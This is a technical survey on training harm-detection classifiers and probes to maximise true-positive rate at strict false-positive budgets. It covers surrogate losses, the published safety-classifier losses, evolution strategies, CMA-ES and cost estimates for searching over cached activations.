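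The experiment closest to a harm filter was on spam detection. The threshold flagged 5% of the validation set, and the metric was the money saved by blocking spam divided by the number of times users would have seen the wrongly blocked results. Compared with equal weights, learned weights scored 1.85 times as high and importance weighting 1.21 times as high. The training data again differed from the test data, with 25% spam in training and 5% in the test set.

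Zhao and colleagues showed that learned weights helped less as models became more flexible. They used networks of 10 to 50 hidden units on handwritten digits, and their metric was the error rate on the worst digit. This fits the argument that class weights matter when the model has to trade some errors against others.

They also considered optimising the validation metric directly over the model's weights, as evolution strategies would, but warned that a model with many weights may overfit a small validation set. Their method fits only α to the validation data. On a wine-price task, the gap between validation and test results did not widen as the number of candidates rose from 100 to 1,000. A direct search over thousands of weights lacks this protection and needs more validation data.

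Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*, replaced weights on examples with a mixture of a few standard losses. They write the metric as

M(θ) = ψ(ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓ_K(θ)) + ε(θ),

where θ is the model's weights, ℓ₁ to ℓ_K are smooth losses, ψ is an unknown function and ε is the error that remains. For a detector, two natural choices are the average loss on harmful messages and the average loss on benign ones. Each round has three steps:

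1. Alter the model slightly several times, and record how the metric and the K losses change. This gives an estimate of the slope of ψ.
2. Use the slope to set a target value for each loss.
3. Train the model by gradient descent until each loss is as close as possible to its target or below it.

The method estimates slopes in only K directions, so it needs few metric measurements. Jiang and colleagues considered it impractical to estimate slopes directly over all the weights of a large model.

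The error ε can be very large for low-FPR metrics. Suppose two detectors score the same 100 benign messages, the budget allows one false alarm, and every harmful message scores 2 in both. In the first detector, two benign messages have a loss of 3 each and the rest have almost none. In the second, one benign message has a loss of 6 and the rest have almost none. The average benign loss is 0.06 in both. A loss of 3 corresponds to a score of about 2.95, so in the first detector two benign messages score above every harmful message. The budget allows only one of them, so the TPR is zero. In the second detector, the only high-scoring benign message fits within the budget, so the TPR is 100%. Any function of the average benign and harmful losses gives both detectors the same value, so it must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points for one of them.

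More training does not remove this error. The method's convergence guarantee includes terms that depend on ε and do not shrink with more steps. Adding losses that focus on the top of the ranking can reduce ε, and Jiang and colleagues suggest combining several ranking losses with different cut-offs. In their experiments, the method did about as well as methods that use the metric's formula, and gave substantial gains only when the formula was unknown. Developers know the formula for TPR at a fixed FPR, so a hand-made surrogate may work just as well for them.

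In *MetricOpt*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to predict the metric from a model's parameters. They froze a trained model and added an adapter, a set of 16 to 256 extra parameters that modify its behaviour. They then fine-tuned the adapter many times with an ordinary loss and recorded the metric during each run. In their image-classification runs, they measured it at about one step in 20 and interpolated the rest. The network learned from these records to predict the metric for any values of the adapter's parameters. A new fine-tuning run then combined the loss gradients with the network's predictions. MetricOpt already uses an evolution-strategies update at this stage, but it scores the altered adapters with the predictor. This is much faster than measuring the metric, but the predictor is less reliable for parameter values unlike those in its training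 records.

Their results for AUCPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, on the CIFAR-10 image data set show how much each level of effort gained:

| Training method | AUCPR |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.6% |
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning of the adapter, keeping the step with the best metric | 90.8% |
| Hand-made AUCPR loss | 94.2% |
| Metric-optimised example weights | 94.6% |
| MetricOpt, starting from cross-entropy | 95.7% |
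| MetricOpt, starting from the AUCPR loss | 96.6% |

MetricOpt improved on cross-entropy by 11.1 points, and the hand-made loss improved on it by 9.6. The 1.5-point difference is too large to be explained by variation between runs, which was only about 0.1 points. Fine-tuning a small adapter with cross-entropy and using the metric to choose the best step gained 6.2 points without any new loss. On two tabular data sets, MetricOpt reached F-measures of 0.693 and 0.801, compared with 0.682 and 0.770 for a cost-sensitive loss.

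Learning the predictor took less than half a day on one GPU in every experiment that Huang and colleagues report. However, TPR at 0.1% FPR depends on far fewer examples than AUCPR and the F-measure do, so its measurements are noisier, and a predictor trained on them would probably be less accurate.

### Losses in safety classifiers

The losses that Anthropic researchers have published for safety classifiers since 2025 are designed by hand. They address a mismatch in training filters that read a conversation as the model writes it. Each training label covers a whole conversation, but the filter gives a score after every token and stops the output as soon as one score passes the threshold, so a conversation's score is in effect its highest token score.

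The output filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* is a language model with an added layer that predicts, after each token, whether the full output will be harmful. The simplest loss applies cross-entropy at every token. Every position then has its own gradient and training is stable, but the loss averages over tokens while the filter acts on the maximum. The alternative is to use the highest probability so far, called the cumulative maximum, as the prediction at each token. This matches the filter's behaviour and improved performance. But at each position the gradient passes only through the highest-scoring token so far, which can make training unstable. The developers therefore blended the two:

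p_t = (1 − ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max σ(z_u), with the maximum over tokens u up to t

Here z_t is the score at token t. The weight ω rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the three-quarter point.

For the linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the maximum with two softer operations. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, then took a weighted average of the cross-entropy across positions, with weights proportional to e^(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the smoothed score. The weights are nearly equal when τ is large and concentrate on the highest-scoring position as τ approaches zero. They used τ = 1.

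For example, a benign conversation of 1,000 tokens might contain one chemical name that scores 2, while every other token scores −4. With equal weights and no smoothing, the chemical name accounts for only about 10% of the loss, even though it alone causes the false alarm. With the exponential weights it accounts for 98%, so training concentrates on that token. Smoothing also makes such mistakes rarer. Averaging the name's score with those of 15 neighbours lowers it from 2 to about −3.6, while a harmful passage of 16 tokens that each score 2 still averages 2.

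The weights help with harmful conversations too. If half of the conversations that share a harmless opening later turn harmful, equal weighting pulls the probability towards one half throughout the opening. Under the exponential weights, a token that scores −4 counts about one four-hundredth as much as one that scores 2, so scoring the opening as harmless barely increases the loss.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Smoothing and exponential weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. Combining them reduced it more than either did alone, and more than the cumulative maximum or the blended version did. The best probe, which read activations from every layer, let about 1.4% of attacks through. The comparison used linear probes, so the blended loss may still be the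 better choice for the fine-tuned language model it was designed for. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the probe flagged benign scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* changes the loss again to reduce false alarms from technical vocabulary. Its probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and applies cross-entropy to the average. Because a window starts at every token, all eight can overlap and contain the same word. This weakens the requirement for several high-scoring windows, since averaging overlapping windows resembles smoothing over a slightly longer stretch. A second term penalises the variance of the window scores, giving high-scoring windows more weight, so an isolated peak adds to the loss. This term applies only to benign conversations, because harmful ones can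 have real peaks in separate places.

The probe's main result is a 35.55% gain in TPR at 1% FPR over the earlier smoothed probe. The ablations show smaller effects, at least on chemical-weapons tests. With the eight-window average, the variance penalty increased log-axis area on these tests by 0.5 to 0.7 points across three language models, which is within the variation between runs for at least two of them. But the penalty helped in all nine combinations of model and averaging rule, so the effect is probably real. Extending the penalty to harmful conversations reduced the area in all nine combinations and, with the eight-window average, eliminated the gain on every model.

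The choice of activations mattered more than the loss. In the same chemical tests, reading activations from the model's MLP layers instead of its residual stream, the running sum that most probes use, added 12.0, 6.6 and 10.9 points on the three models. The eight-window average and the variance penalty together added only 1.7 to 2.8 points over the earlier smoothed probe. It therefore makes sense to compare activations before spending much time on losses. The new loss was less useful outside weapons topics. On general high-stakes conversations, it gained about one point or less on average, and on the MT Samples set it lowered the area from 86.2% to 79.9% for a Llama model. These conversations were about a tenth as long, which may leave less sustained evidence to average.

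None of these losses includes an FPR budget. They make training resemble the way the filter combines token scores, and the developers apply the budget afterwards by setting the threshold. Results at a strict budget could still improve, but the published comparisons don't show by how much because they don't include a surrogate for TPR at the target FPR.

### When to try evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are worth trying only if the TPR of a detector trained with a well-tuned surrogate falls short, by more than the sampling error, of the best TPR that the same kind of detector could reach. That best TPR is known only in simulations, but the other detectors trained during tuning give some indication of it.

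Developers can save the detectors from every class weight, temperature and FPR range they tried, then compute the same surrogate loss and the TPR at the FPR budget for each. If the detector with the lowest loss also has the highest TPR, or is within sampling error of it, a direct search would probably improve TPR very little. If a detector with a clearly worse loss has a clearly higher TPR, and its TPR is still higher on fresh messages, relying on the surrogate is reducing recall.

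The comparison should use data from the same source as the training data, because a loss can also fail to predict performance on unfamiliar attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that classifiers with only their last layers retrained had much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. They think the larger underlying model helped the partly retrained classifiers generalise. Optimising TPR on the validation data would not necessarily fix such a mismatch, but more varied data might.

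On the earlier example's test set of 10,000 benign and 1,000 harmful messages, the two sources of error in TPR at 0.1% FPR combine to about 2.9 points. Two detectors scored on the same messages share some of that error, so the difference between them is usually more precise. Even so, a two-point gap would be a reason to collect more benign messages before starting a search. A ten-point gap would justify the search if it persisted on new data.

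## How evolution strategies turn metric scores into a weight update

If a gap that large persists on new messages, developers can optimize the metric directly with evolution strategies (ES). The metric jumps as the weights change, but its average over random changes to the weights varies smoothly and therefore has a slope. Developers can estimate that slope by measuring the metric on randomly altered copies of the detector.

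### The smoothed metric

Let θ stand for the detector's d weights and F(θ) for the metric on some data set. To make an altered copy, ES adds a random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the perturbation scale. The copy's weights are θ + σε, where ε is a list of d standard normal numbers. The smoothed metric is the average over all possible copies:

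J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Salimans, Ho and colleagues used ES to train networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their 2017 paper, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describes J as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective.

The slope of J follows from a rearrangement that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, call the log-likelihood trick. The average is an integral over every possible setting z of the weights,

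J(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z; θ) dz,

where p is the normal density centred on θ. Moving θ shifts this density, but the metric at any given point z stays the same. We therefore differentiate p and leave F alone:

∇J(θ) = ∫ F(z) ∇p(z; θ) dz = ∫ F(z) [∇ln p(z; θ)] p(z; θ) dz

The second step uses ∇p = p·∇ln p, which turns the integral back into an average over copies. For the normal density, ln p is a constant minus ‖z − θ‖²/(2σ²), so its gradient is (z − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. This gives

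∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

F only needs to have a finite average, and a metric between 0 and 1 always does.

The obvious estimate is the mean of F(θ + σε)ε/σ over a random population of copies, but it is needlessly noisy. Suppose every copy has a TPR of 80%. The true slope is zero, but the estimate is 0.8/σ times the mean of the random draws, which is never exactly zero in a finite sample. Scoring each ε together with its mirror image −ε removes this error. With N mirrored pairs, the estimate is

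ĝ = (1/(2Nσ)) Σᵢ [F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)] εᵢ.

The paired estimate has the same expected value as before, since −ε is as likely as ε. A pair whose two copies score the same now adds nothing to the update, and any other pair pushes the weights towards the copy with the better score.

### A single harmful message

Suppose a detector has one weight, θ, and catches the only harmful message in its data set when θ exceeds 1. At θ = 0, the catch rate and its derivative are both zero. With σ = 1, about 16% of altered copies have weights above 1 and catch the message, so the smoothed catch rate is 0.159. The slope of the smoothed rate with respect to θ is the normal density at the threshold, φ((1 − θ)/σ)/σ, which is 0.242 here. An estimate of this slope from 100 mirrored pairs would typically be within about 0.04 of the true value.

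With a step size of 1 and exact slopes, θ moves to 0.24, 0.54, 0.90 and then 1.30, so the detector catches the message after four steps. Further steps would keep raising θ. At 1.30 many copies still fall below 1, so a larger θ improves the smoothed metric even though it leaves the plain count unchanged.

Everything in this example depends on σ:

| σ | Smoothed catch rate at θ = 0 | Slope at θ = 0 |
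|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.040 |

At σ = 0.1, a copy would need a draw ten standard deviations above the mean to cross the step. In practice, both copies in every pair get the same score, so ES doesn't change the weights, and neither does gradient descent. The slope is steepest when σ equals the distance to the step.

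### The loop

A full run repeats the same few operations:

```
choose starting weights θ, scale σ, step size α, number of pairs N
repeat:
    pick the messages for this step
    for i = 1 to N:
        draw ε_i, one standard normal number per weight
        a_i = F(θ + σ ε_i) on those messages
        b_i = F(θ - σ ε_i) on the same messages
    replace the 2N values a and b by shaped values (ranks or z-scores)
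    θ = θ + α / (2Nσ) * sum over i of (a_i - b_i) ε_i
    now and then: measure F(θ) on validation data and save θ
```

Validation uses θ without noise because developers will deploy that version of the detector. Its metric can be well above or below the average metric of the altered copies.

Published step sizes are not directly comparable because papers scale the update differently. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) omits the factor of ½, so its estimate averages twice the slope of J. Other papers fold 1/σ into α.

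The loop is easy to spread over many machines. Salimans and colleagues gave all their workers the same random seeds, so each worker could rebuild every ε itself and only had to send out its fitness values. A walking task that took 11 hours on one machine took ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores.

Scoring both copies of a pair on the same messages removes much of the sampling noise. Suppose their TPR is around 80% on 1,000 harmful messages. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points if each copy gets its own random sample, but only about 0.45 points if they share a sample and disagree on 2% of it. Sharing the benign messages matters even more at a tight FPR budget, where the same detector can score 0% on one small batch and 100% on another.

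Experiments on whether the whole population should share a batch are less clear. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (Lenc, Elsen and colleagues, 2019) trained image classifiers with ES. On MNIST's handwritten digits, giving each copy its own batch worked better. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the copies being compared consistently needed to share a batch, perhaps because harder images make fitness vary more between batches. The best arrangement gave each machine its own batch and compared copies only within a machine. Detection metrics with a strict budget are probably closer to the CIFAR-10 case. For a small detector, scoring every copy on the entire training set is simplest.

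### Fitness shaping

The raw metric values may include outliers. Suppose eight copies have TPRs of 81%, 80% (five copies), 79% and 0%, where the last copy crashed and the program recorded a zero. A z-score subtracts the population's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The crash inflates the standard deviation to 26 points, so the z-scores of the 81% and 79% copies differ by only 0.08, while the crashed copy's z-score of −2.6 dominates the update.

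Ranks limit the damage. Wierstra and colleagues sort the λ copies from best to worst and give the k-th copy the utility

u_k = max(0, ln(λ/2 + 1) − ln k) / Σⱼ max(0, ln(λ/2 + 1) − ln j) − 1/λ.

With λ = 8, the best copy gets a utility of 0.37, the next two get 0.16 and 0.03, the fourth gets −0.06, and the bottom four all get −0.125. The crashed copy therefore counts no more than the 79% copy. Wierstra and colleagues found that the formula hardly matters as long as it depends only on rank, and utilities that fall evenly with rank also work. Even spacing suits mirrored pairs better because, under the formula above, a pair with both copies in the bottom half adds nothing to the update, even if one copy is clearly better.

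Detection metrics produce many ties, which a sorting routine will break arbitrarily. If all eight copies have the same TPR, arbitrary ranks would still move the weights in a random direction. Tied copies should each get the average of their utilities, which in the example is about −0.02 for each of the five copies at 80%. With z-scores, the standard deviation is zero when every copy ties, so the code should skip that update instead of dividing by zero.

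Ties are common enough to plan for. For a metric that counts correct answers on B examples, Cho and Han estimate the chance that a mirrored pair ties as

q ≈ 1 / √(4π·B·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where p is the current share of correct answers and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' answers. On maths problems with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, this formula was off by 0.02 on average. TPR at a fixed threshold is the same kind of count. With a TPR of 80% and a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives q = 35% for 80 harmful messages and 10% for 1,000. A larger σ makes the copies disagree more often, which lowers ρ and makes ties rarer. The tie-breaking term described earlier also helps.

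Z-scores can fail with very small populations. Cho and Han z-score the difference within each pair. With only two pairs, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 unless the two differences are equal, whether the gap between them is one message or half the data set. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on two tasks with two pairs per step. Accuracy collapsed in all six cases with z-scores but in none with raw differences, where it improved in five.

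Raw differences also shrink as the copies become harder to tell apart, which makes the updates smaller. Ranks and z-scores remove this slowdown, so developers who use them should lower α towards the end of a run.

### Choosing sigma

For a linear detector, σ has a simple interpretation. Changing the weights by σε changes the score of message i by a normal random amount with standard deviation σ‖xᵢ‖, where ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of its feature vector. At a fixed threshold t, the smoothed TPR is therefore

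J = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ((sᵢ − t)/(σ‖xᵢ‖)),

where m and sᵢ are as before and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is almost the same function as the hand-made smooth TPR discussed earlier, with σ‖xᵢ‖ as the temperature, and it involves the same trade-off between stalling and blurring. In this simple case, gradient descent can maximise J more cheaply than ES. ES is more useful when no such formula exists, for example when each copy sets its own threshold from sorted benign scores or when the detector is a language model that answers in words.

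The formula can also be used to choose a starting value for σ. In the first example, the message that scored 1.20 was 0.30 below the threshold of 1.50. If a probe reads 4,096 activations, each scaled to unit variance, ‖x‖ is about 64, so σ should be about 0.30/64, or 0.005. A large data set has more messages close to the threshold, so it allows a smaller σ.

A small σ, which theory for smooth objectives recommends, can be a poor choice for detection metrics. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that, for ES with many weights, the update approaches the ordinary gradient of F when σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The proof assumes that F is smooth in some region around the current weights. A count on a finite data set meets this condition almost everywhere because it is flat there, but its gradient is then zero, so the update approaches zero too. When σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d,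 the same analysis finds cubic functions for which the update grows without bound. That can't happen with a metric between 0 and 1, because the slope of the smoothed objective J never exceeds about 0.4/σ. According to *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), ES with many weights behaves much like measuring slopes by small steps. At larger σ, however, it still follows the slope of the smoothed objective, which is the one developers need for detection metrics.

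However, too large a σ can move the optimum. Suppose the TPR is 100% when a single weight is between 0 and 0.2, 60% when it is between 2 and 6, and zero elsewhere. With σ = 0.05, the smoothed TPR is 95% in the middle of the narrow range and 60% in the middle of the wide one. With σ = 1, it is 10% in the narrow range and 57% in the wide one, so ES would converge to a detector with a TPR of 60%. Favoring wide ranges sometimes helps, since a narrow peak may reflect a chance pattern in the sample. Developers can check by continuing the run with a smaller σ and seeing whether the metric improves on new data.

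A model can improve even when σ is so large that every altered copy scores worse than the current model. Salimans and colleagues had called it crucial that random changes occasionally produce a better copy. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per step. With σ = 0.001, every copy was worse than the current model for most of the run, yet the model kept improving. With σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies beat the current model, but training made much less progress. They saw the same pattern in an image classifier with 60,000 weights, which is closer to the size of many detectors.

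Random changes in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. With 4,096 weights, ‖ε‖² is about 4,096, give or take 90, or 2%. If the metric falls off equally in every direction, a change of that length might lower every copy's score by about 5 points, but the drop would vary by only about 0.1 points between copies. A slope that makes some copies score a point higher than others is still easy to detect when the copies are compared. The update can be much shorter than the changes ES tested, so it avoids most of the loss. Dailey and colleagues also scored the same 300 directions at several values of σ and found that the results at large and small σ were mostly positively correlated.

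A practical way to choose σ is to score about 50 pairs at each of several values before training. σ is too small if most pairs tie, and too large if nearly all copies perform no better than chance, because their ranking then has little to do with the detector's current weights.

The effective σ can also drift during a run. TPR at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all the weights of a linear detector leaves the metric unchanged but halves the effect of the noise. The search can raise J just by enlarging the weights, until the noise is too small to move any message across the threshold. Rescaling the weights to a fixed length after each update prevents this. Salimans and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, for a similar reason.

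### How noisy the direction is

A population of a few hundred copies tests only a few hundred directions, while even a small probe may have thousands of weights. To see how far the estimate ĝ can be from the true direction, suppose F is a straight slope g near the current weights. Each pair's difference is then 2σ(g·εᵢ), and the estimate becomes

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (g·εᵢ) εᵢ.

Its component along g averages ‖g‖, as it should. But its expected squared length is ‖g‖²(N + d + 1)/N, which is much larger than ‖g‖² when d exceeds N. The extra length is sideways movement. Dividing the component along g by the root of the expected squared length gives the approximate cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true slope:

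cosine ≈ √(N / (N + d + 1))

The cosine is 0.15 with 100 pairs and 4,096 weights, and about 0.00006 with 30 pairs and 8 billion weights. Dailey and colleagues derive nearly the same result for z-scored single copies, where averaging N of them leaves the uphill part of the update unchanged and shrinks the sideways part in proportion to 1/√N. Jumps in a detection metric add noise, so real cosines will be somewhat lower.

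Steps with a cosine of 0.15 can still make progress together, because their uphill parts add up while their sideways parts largely cancel. If the slope stays roughly constant for 41 steps of 100 pairs each, their sum is about as accurate as one step with 4,100 pairs, which has a cosine of 0.71. The 4,100 pairs require 8,200 evaluations of the metric.

This works only if the steps are short. A convergence theorem in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) limits the step size to 1/(L(1 + C²/N)), where L measures how quickly the slope changes and C measures how large the noise is relative to the slope. For the linear case above, C² is d + 1, so the limit equals the squared cosine divided by L. With 100 pairs and 4,096 weights, ES steps can be only about one fortieth as large as those of exact gradient ascent. Worst-case limits tend to be too strict, though. Cho and Han point out that L can be as high as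 2/σ² for a count-based metric, which would rule out step sizes that work in practice.

Lenc and colleagues measured the effect of population size by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 359,000 weights, using cross-entropy as the fitness. Ordinary gradient training reached 88.7% accuracy. ES reached 80.0% with 10,000 copies per step, 86.3% with 50,000, 88.2% with 100,000 and 89.5% with 200,000. For single copies, the formula gives cosines of about 0.16, 0.35, 0.47 and 0.60 at these population sizes, so accuracy rose with the cosine, with diminishing returns. Using accuracy as the fitness gave worse results, which they attributed to its coarse steps on batches of 256 images.

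The formula treats every direction as equally important. Salimans and colleagues point out that giving a linear model each input twice doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. The cosine falls, but half of the sideways movement now has no effect on the scores. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) says that the success of ES on language models with a population of 30 overturns a belief that it needs thousands of copies. Such a small population probably works because few of a large model's directions affect the metric much.

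For a fixed number of evaluations, separate copies can work better than mirrored pairs. On an exactly linear metric, 200 separate copies with their mean fitness subtracted give a cosine about 1.4 times as high as 100 pairs do. The advantage of pairs is that they cancel curvature completely, even when it differs between directions.

### Other gradient-free methods

The loop above adds noise of the same size to every weight. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns how large the noise should be in each direction. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, raising both weights changes the scores a lot, while raising one and lowering the other changes almost nothing. CMA-ES can learn to take short steps in the first direction and long ones in the second. At each step it draws copies from a normal distribution, ranks them and moves the centre to a weighted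 average of the better half. It then stretches the distribution along directions that recently led to improvement, and adjusts the overall step size according to whether successive steps point the same way.

*Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies for continuous problems. Its population can be small, with a usual default of 12 copies for 20 weights. But for d weights, the covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 210 for 20 weights and 8.4 million for 4,096. According to *An Evolutionary Algorithm of Linear complexity* (2019), the computation for the main steps grows with d² and that for sampling with d³. If the algorithm keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, computation grows linearly with d, but it can't represent the link between the two features in the example.

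Natural evolution strategies (NES) adapt the noise by following the slope of J with respect to the distribution's parameters. Wierstra and colleagues noticed that the plain slope becomes unstable as σ shrinks, because the update grows as 1/σ. They replaced it with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution of copies. For the centre of the distribution, this multiplies the slope by σ², giving σE[F(θ + σε)ε], so a small σ produces small steps.

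Full NES learns a covariance matrix, and the computation this takes grows with d³. Separable NES, which Lenc and colleagues used, has one σ per weight, so its computation grows only linearly with d. It raises a weight's σ when copies with unusually large changes to that weight score well, and lowers it when they score badly. With a single fixed σ, NES reduces to the loop above, apart from a constant factor in the step size. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ, so a fixed value is a reasonable first choice.

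Two-point zeroth-order methods, such as MeZO, are ES with a single mirrored pair per step. For 4,096 weights the cosine is only 0.016, but each step needs just two evaluations, so a run can take many more steps. Cho and Han show that for continuous objectives such as cross-entropy, N single-pair steps, each with a step size N times smaller, move the weights about as far and with about as much noise as one step with N pairs. With a detection metric, many single pairs would tie and leave the weights unchanged. Two-point methods also can't score many copies in parallel within a step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports that training a language model from scratch needed large populations, so two-point methods are unsuitable for that task.

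Genetic algorithms keep a set of good candidates, combine and alter them, and discard the worst. They depend on finding better candidates, which is hard when there are many weights. In a linear problem with 4,096 weights, the best of 30 random directions has a cosine of about 0.03 with the true slope, compared with about 0.09 for a fitness-weighted average of all 30. Dailey and colleagues trained a model on Sudoku by moving it a short way towards the best of 30 copies at each step. The model improved, but clearly less than with the averaged update. Genetic algorithms are better suited to discrete choices, such as which layers to read, where averaging two candidates makes no sense.

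| Problem | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred weights | CMA-ES | Cost grows with d² or d³ |
| Thousands to hundreds of thousands of weights | ES with fixed σ and mirrored pairs, or separable NES | Needs hundreds of copies per step or many steps |
| Millions of weights or more | ES with fixed σ, or a two-point method if memory is short | Very noisy directions |
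| Discrete choices | Genetic algorithm | Must find better candidates by chance |

The boundaries in this table are rough and depend on how long one evaluation takes. A developer who can score a probe on 100,000 stored messages in a few milliseconds can evaluate thousands of copies per step.

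## Training small detectors: probes, output layers and combination weights

Scoring a probe on 100,000 messages takes milliseconds only if developers have already stored the activations it reads. Computing those activations takes far longer, but the language model needs to process each message only once, because the activations don't change as long as the model stays frozen. This also works for the output layer of a fine-tuned classifier, which is in effect a linear probe on the last hidden layer.

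### The procedure

A full run has six steps:

1. Run the frozen language model once over every labelled message and store the activations.
2. Split the messages into a training set, a search set and a check set, keeping reworded versions of the same message together.
3. Train the probe on the training set with cross-entropy, or with whichever surrogate loss did best in earlier tuning.
4. Choose which numbers to refine and freeze the rest.
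5. Run ES or CMA-ES from the trained values, using the detection metric on the search set as the fitness.
6. Compare the refined detector with the starting one on the check set, and keep the starting one unless the refined one is clearly better.

The search needs a separate set of messages because the probe has already fitted the training set. The probe's TPR on the training messages may be close to 100%, which leaves little to improve, and cross-entropy training has lowered the scores of the benign messages that would otherwise set the threshold.

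Public data sets are often too small for a three-way split. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trained safety monitors on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 harmful and harmless prompts for training and 1,700 for testing. Even if all 1,700 test prompts were harmless, a 0.1% FPR limit would allow only one false alarm. Developers who want a strict limit will usually have to add their own benign traffic.

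For the last step, it helps to count the harmful messages on which the two detectors disagree. Suppose the refined probe catches 40 out of 1,000 that the original missed, and misses 22 that the original caught. TPR rises by 1.8 points, with a standard error of √(40 + 22)/1,000, or 0.8 points, before allowing for error in the thresholds. This is weak evidence of an improvement, and a cautious developer would collect more data or keep the original.

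### What a step costs

Suppose the cache holds one vector of 4,096 activations for each of 100,000 messages. Scoring one message takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so scoring 100 candidates on the whole cache takes

100 × 100,000 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 82 billion operations.

An accelerator that performs 100 trillion operations a second can do this in less than a millisecond. At two bytes per number, the cache is 0.8 GB and fits in the accelerator's memory. A run of 1,000 steps needs about a second of arithmetic. Sorting the scores will probably take longer than computing them.

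Building the cache takes much more computation. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so processing 100,000 messages of 500 tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about ten million times as many as one ES step. At 400 trillion operations a second, that takes a little over half an hour. Developers only do this once, and they would have had to do it anyway to train the probe with cross-entropy.

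The saving disappears if the search changes any layer below the probe. A probe on layer 20 reads activations that depend on all the layers up to that one, so if the candidates differ in layer 10, the model must process every message once per candidate. One step with 100 candidates then takes 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times as many as before. Part of the saving remains if the changes are near the top. For a classifier that uses the final layer, developers can store every token's activations just below the lowest changed layer and recompute only from there. Changing the last two of 32 layers this way takes about a sixteenth of the computation of a full pass. Updating the language model also makes the stored activations useless, and the developers then have to retrain the probe.

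Even with a frozen model, long conversations can increase storage and training time. If the detector averages its token scores, it only needs one stored vector per conversation, because a linear probe's average score over the tokens equals its score on the average activation. A detector that uses the highest token score needs a vector for every token, because the maximum can't be computed from the average activation. For 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens, these vectors take up 819 GB. The arithmetic for one step still takes only about a second, but reading them from a disk at 5 GB a second takes nearly three minutes.

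Developers can shrink the cache to 41 GB by storing only the 50 tokens in each conversation that the starting probe scores highest. An altered probe may give its highest score to a token outside the cache, so developers should rebuild the cache occasionally. They can save more by searching over fewer numbers.

### Choosing what to search over

Searching over all 4,096 weights gives ES the most flexibility, but also the most room to overfit. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a threshold can separate any 4,097 vectors into any two groups, unless the vectors are affinely dependent. With a search set smaller than that, some weights will therefore give a perfect score even if the labels are random. A larger search set helps less than its size suggests, because at a 0.1% false-positive budget a few high-scoring benign messages determine the threshold. Short runs and a penalty on the distance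 from the starting weights reduce the risk of overfitting.

A safer choice is to search over a few dozen numbers that control how existing parts combine. The probes saved while tuning the surrogate are natural candidates. A mixture of K of them has the score

s = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_K s_K,

and the search adjusts only the coefficients a₁ to a_K. If all the probes are linear and read the same activations, the mixture is itself a linear probe, with weights a₁w₁ + … + a_K w_K, so it costs no more to run than one of them.

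Mixing can help when the probes make different mistakes. Suppose two probes each give every harmful message a score of 2. One benign message scores 3 on the first probe and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 3, and the rest score 0 on both. If the budget allows no false alarms, neither probe alone can catch any harmful messages, because each gives a benign message a higher score. The sum of the two scores is 4 for every harmful message and at most 3 for a benign one, so a threshold between 3 and 4 separates them.

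ES also works far better with fewer parameters. With 100 mirrored pairs, the approximate cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.15 for 4,096 weights but 0.95 for ten coefficients. CMA-ES is also practical with ten coefficients. The cache for ten detectors stores ten scores per token, so the long conversations that took up 819 GB before need only 2 GB.

The same kind of search can set the weights for probes on different layers, or the number of tokens in a moving average. Window length is a whole number, so it's simplest to repeat the run for each of four or five lengths. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield and colleagues add higher-order terms to a linear probe, each of the form λ(z·u)ᵏ, where z is the activation vector, u is a learned direction and k is the order. They trained these terms with cross-entropy, one order at a time. A developer could instead freeze the directions,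 store the values of (z·u)ᵏ for every message, and search only over the coefficients λ, which are the weights of a linear classifier on the stored values.

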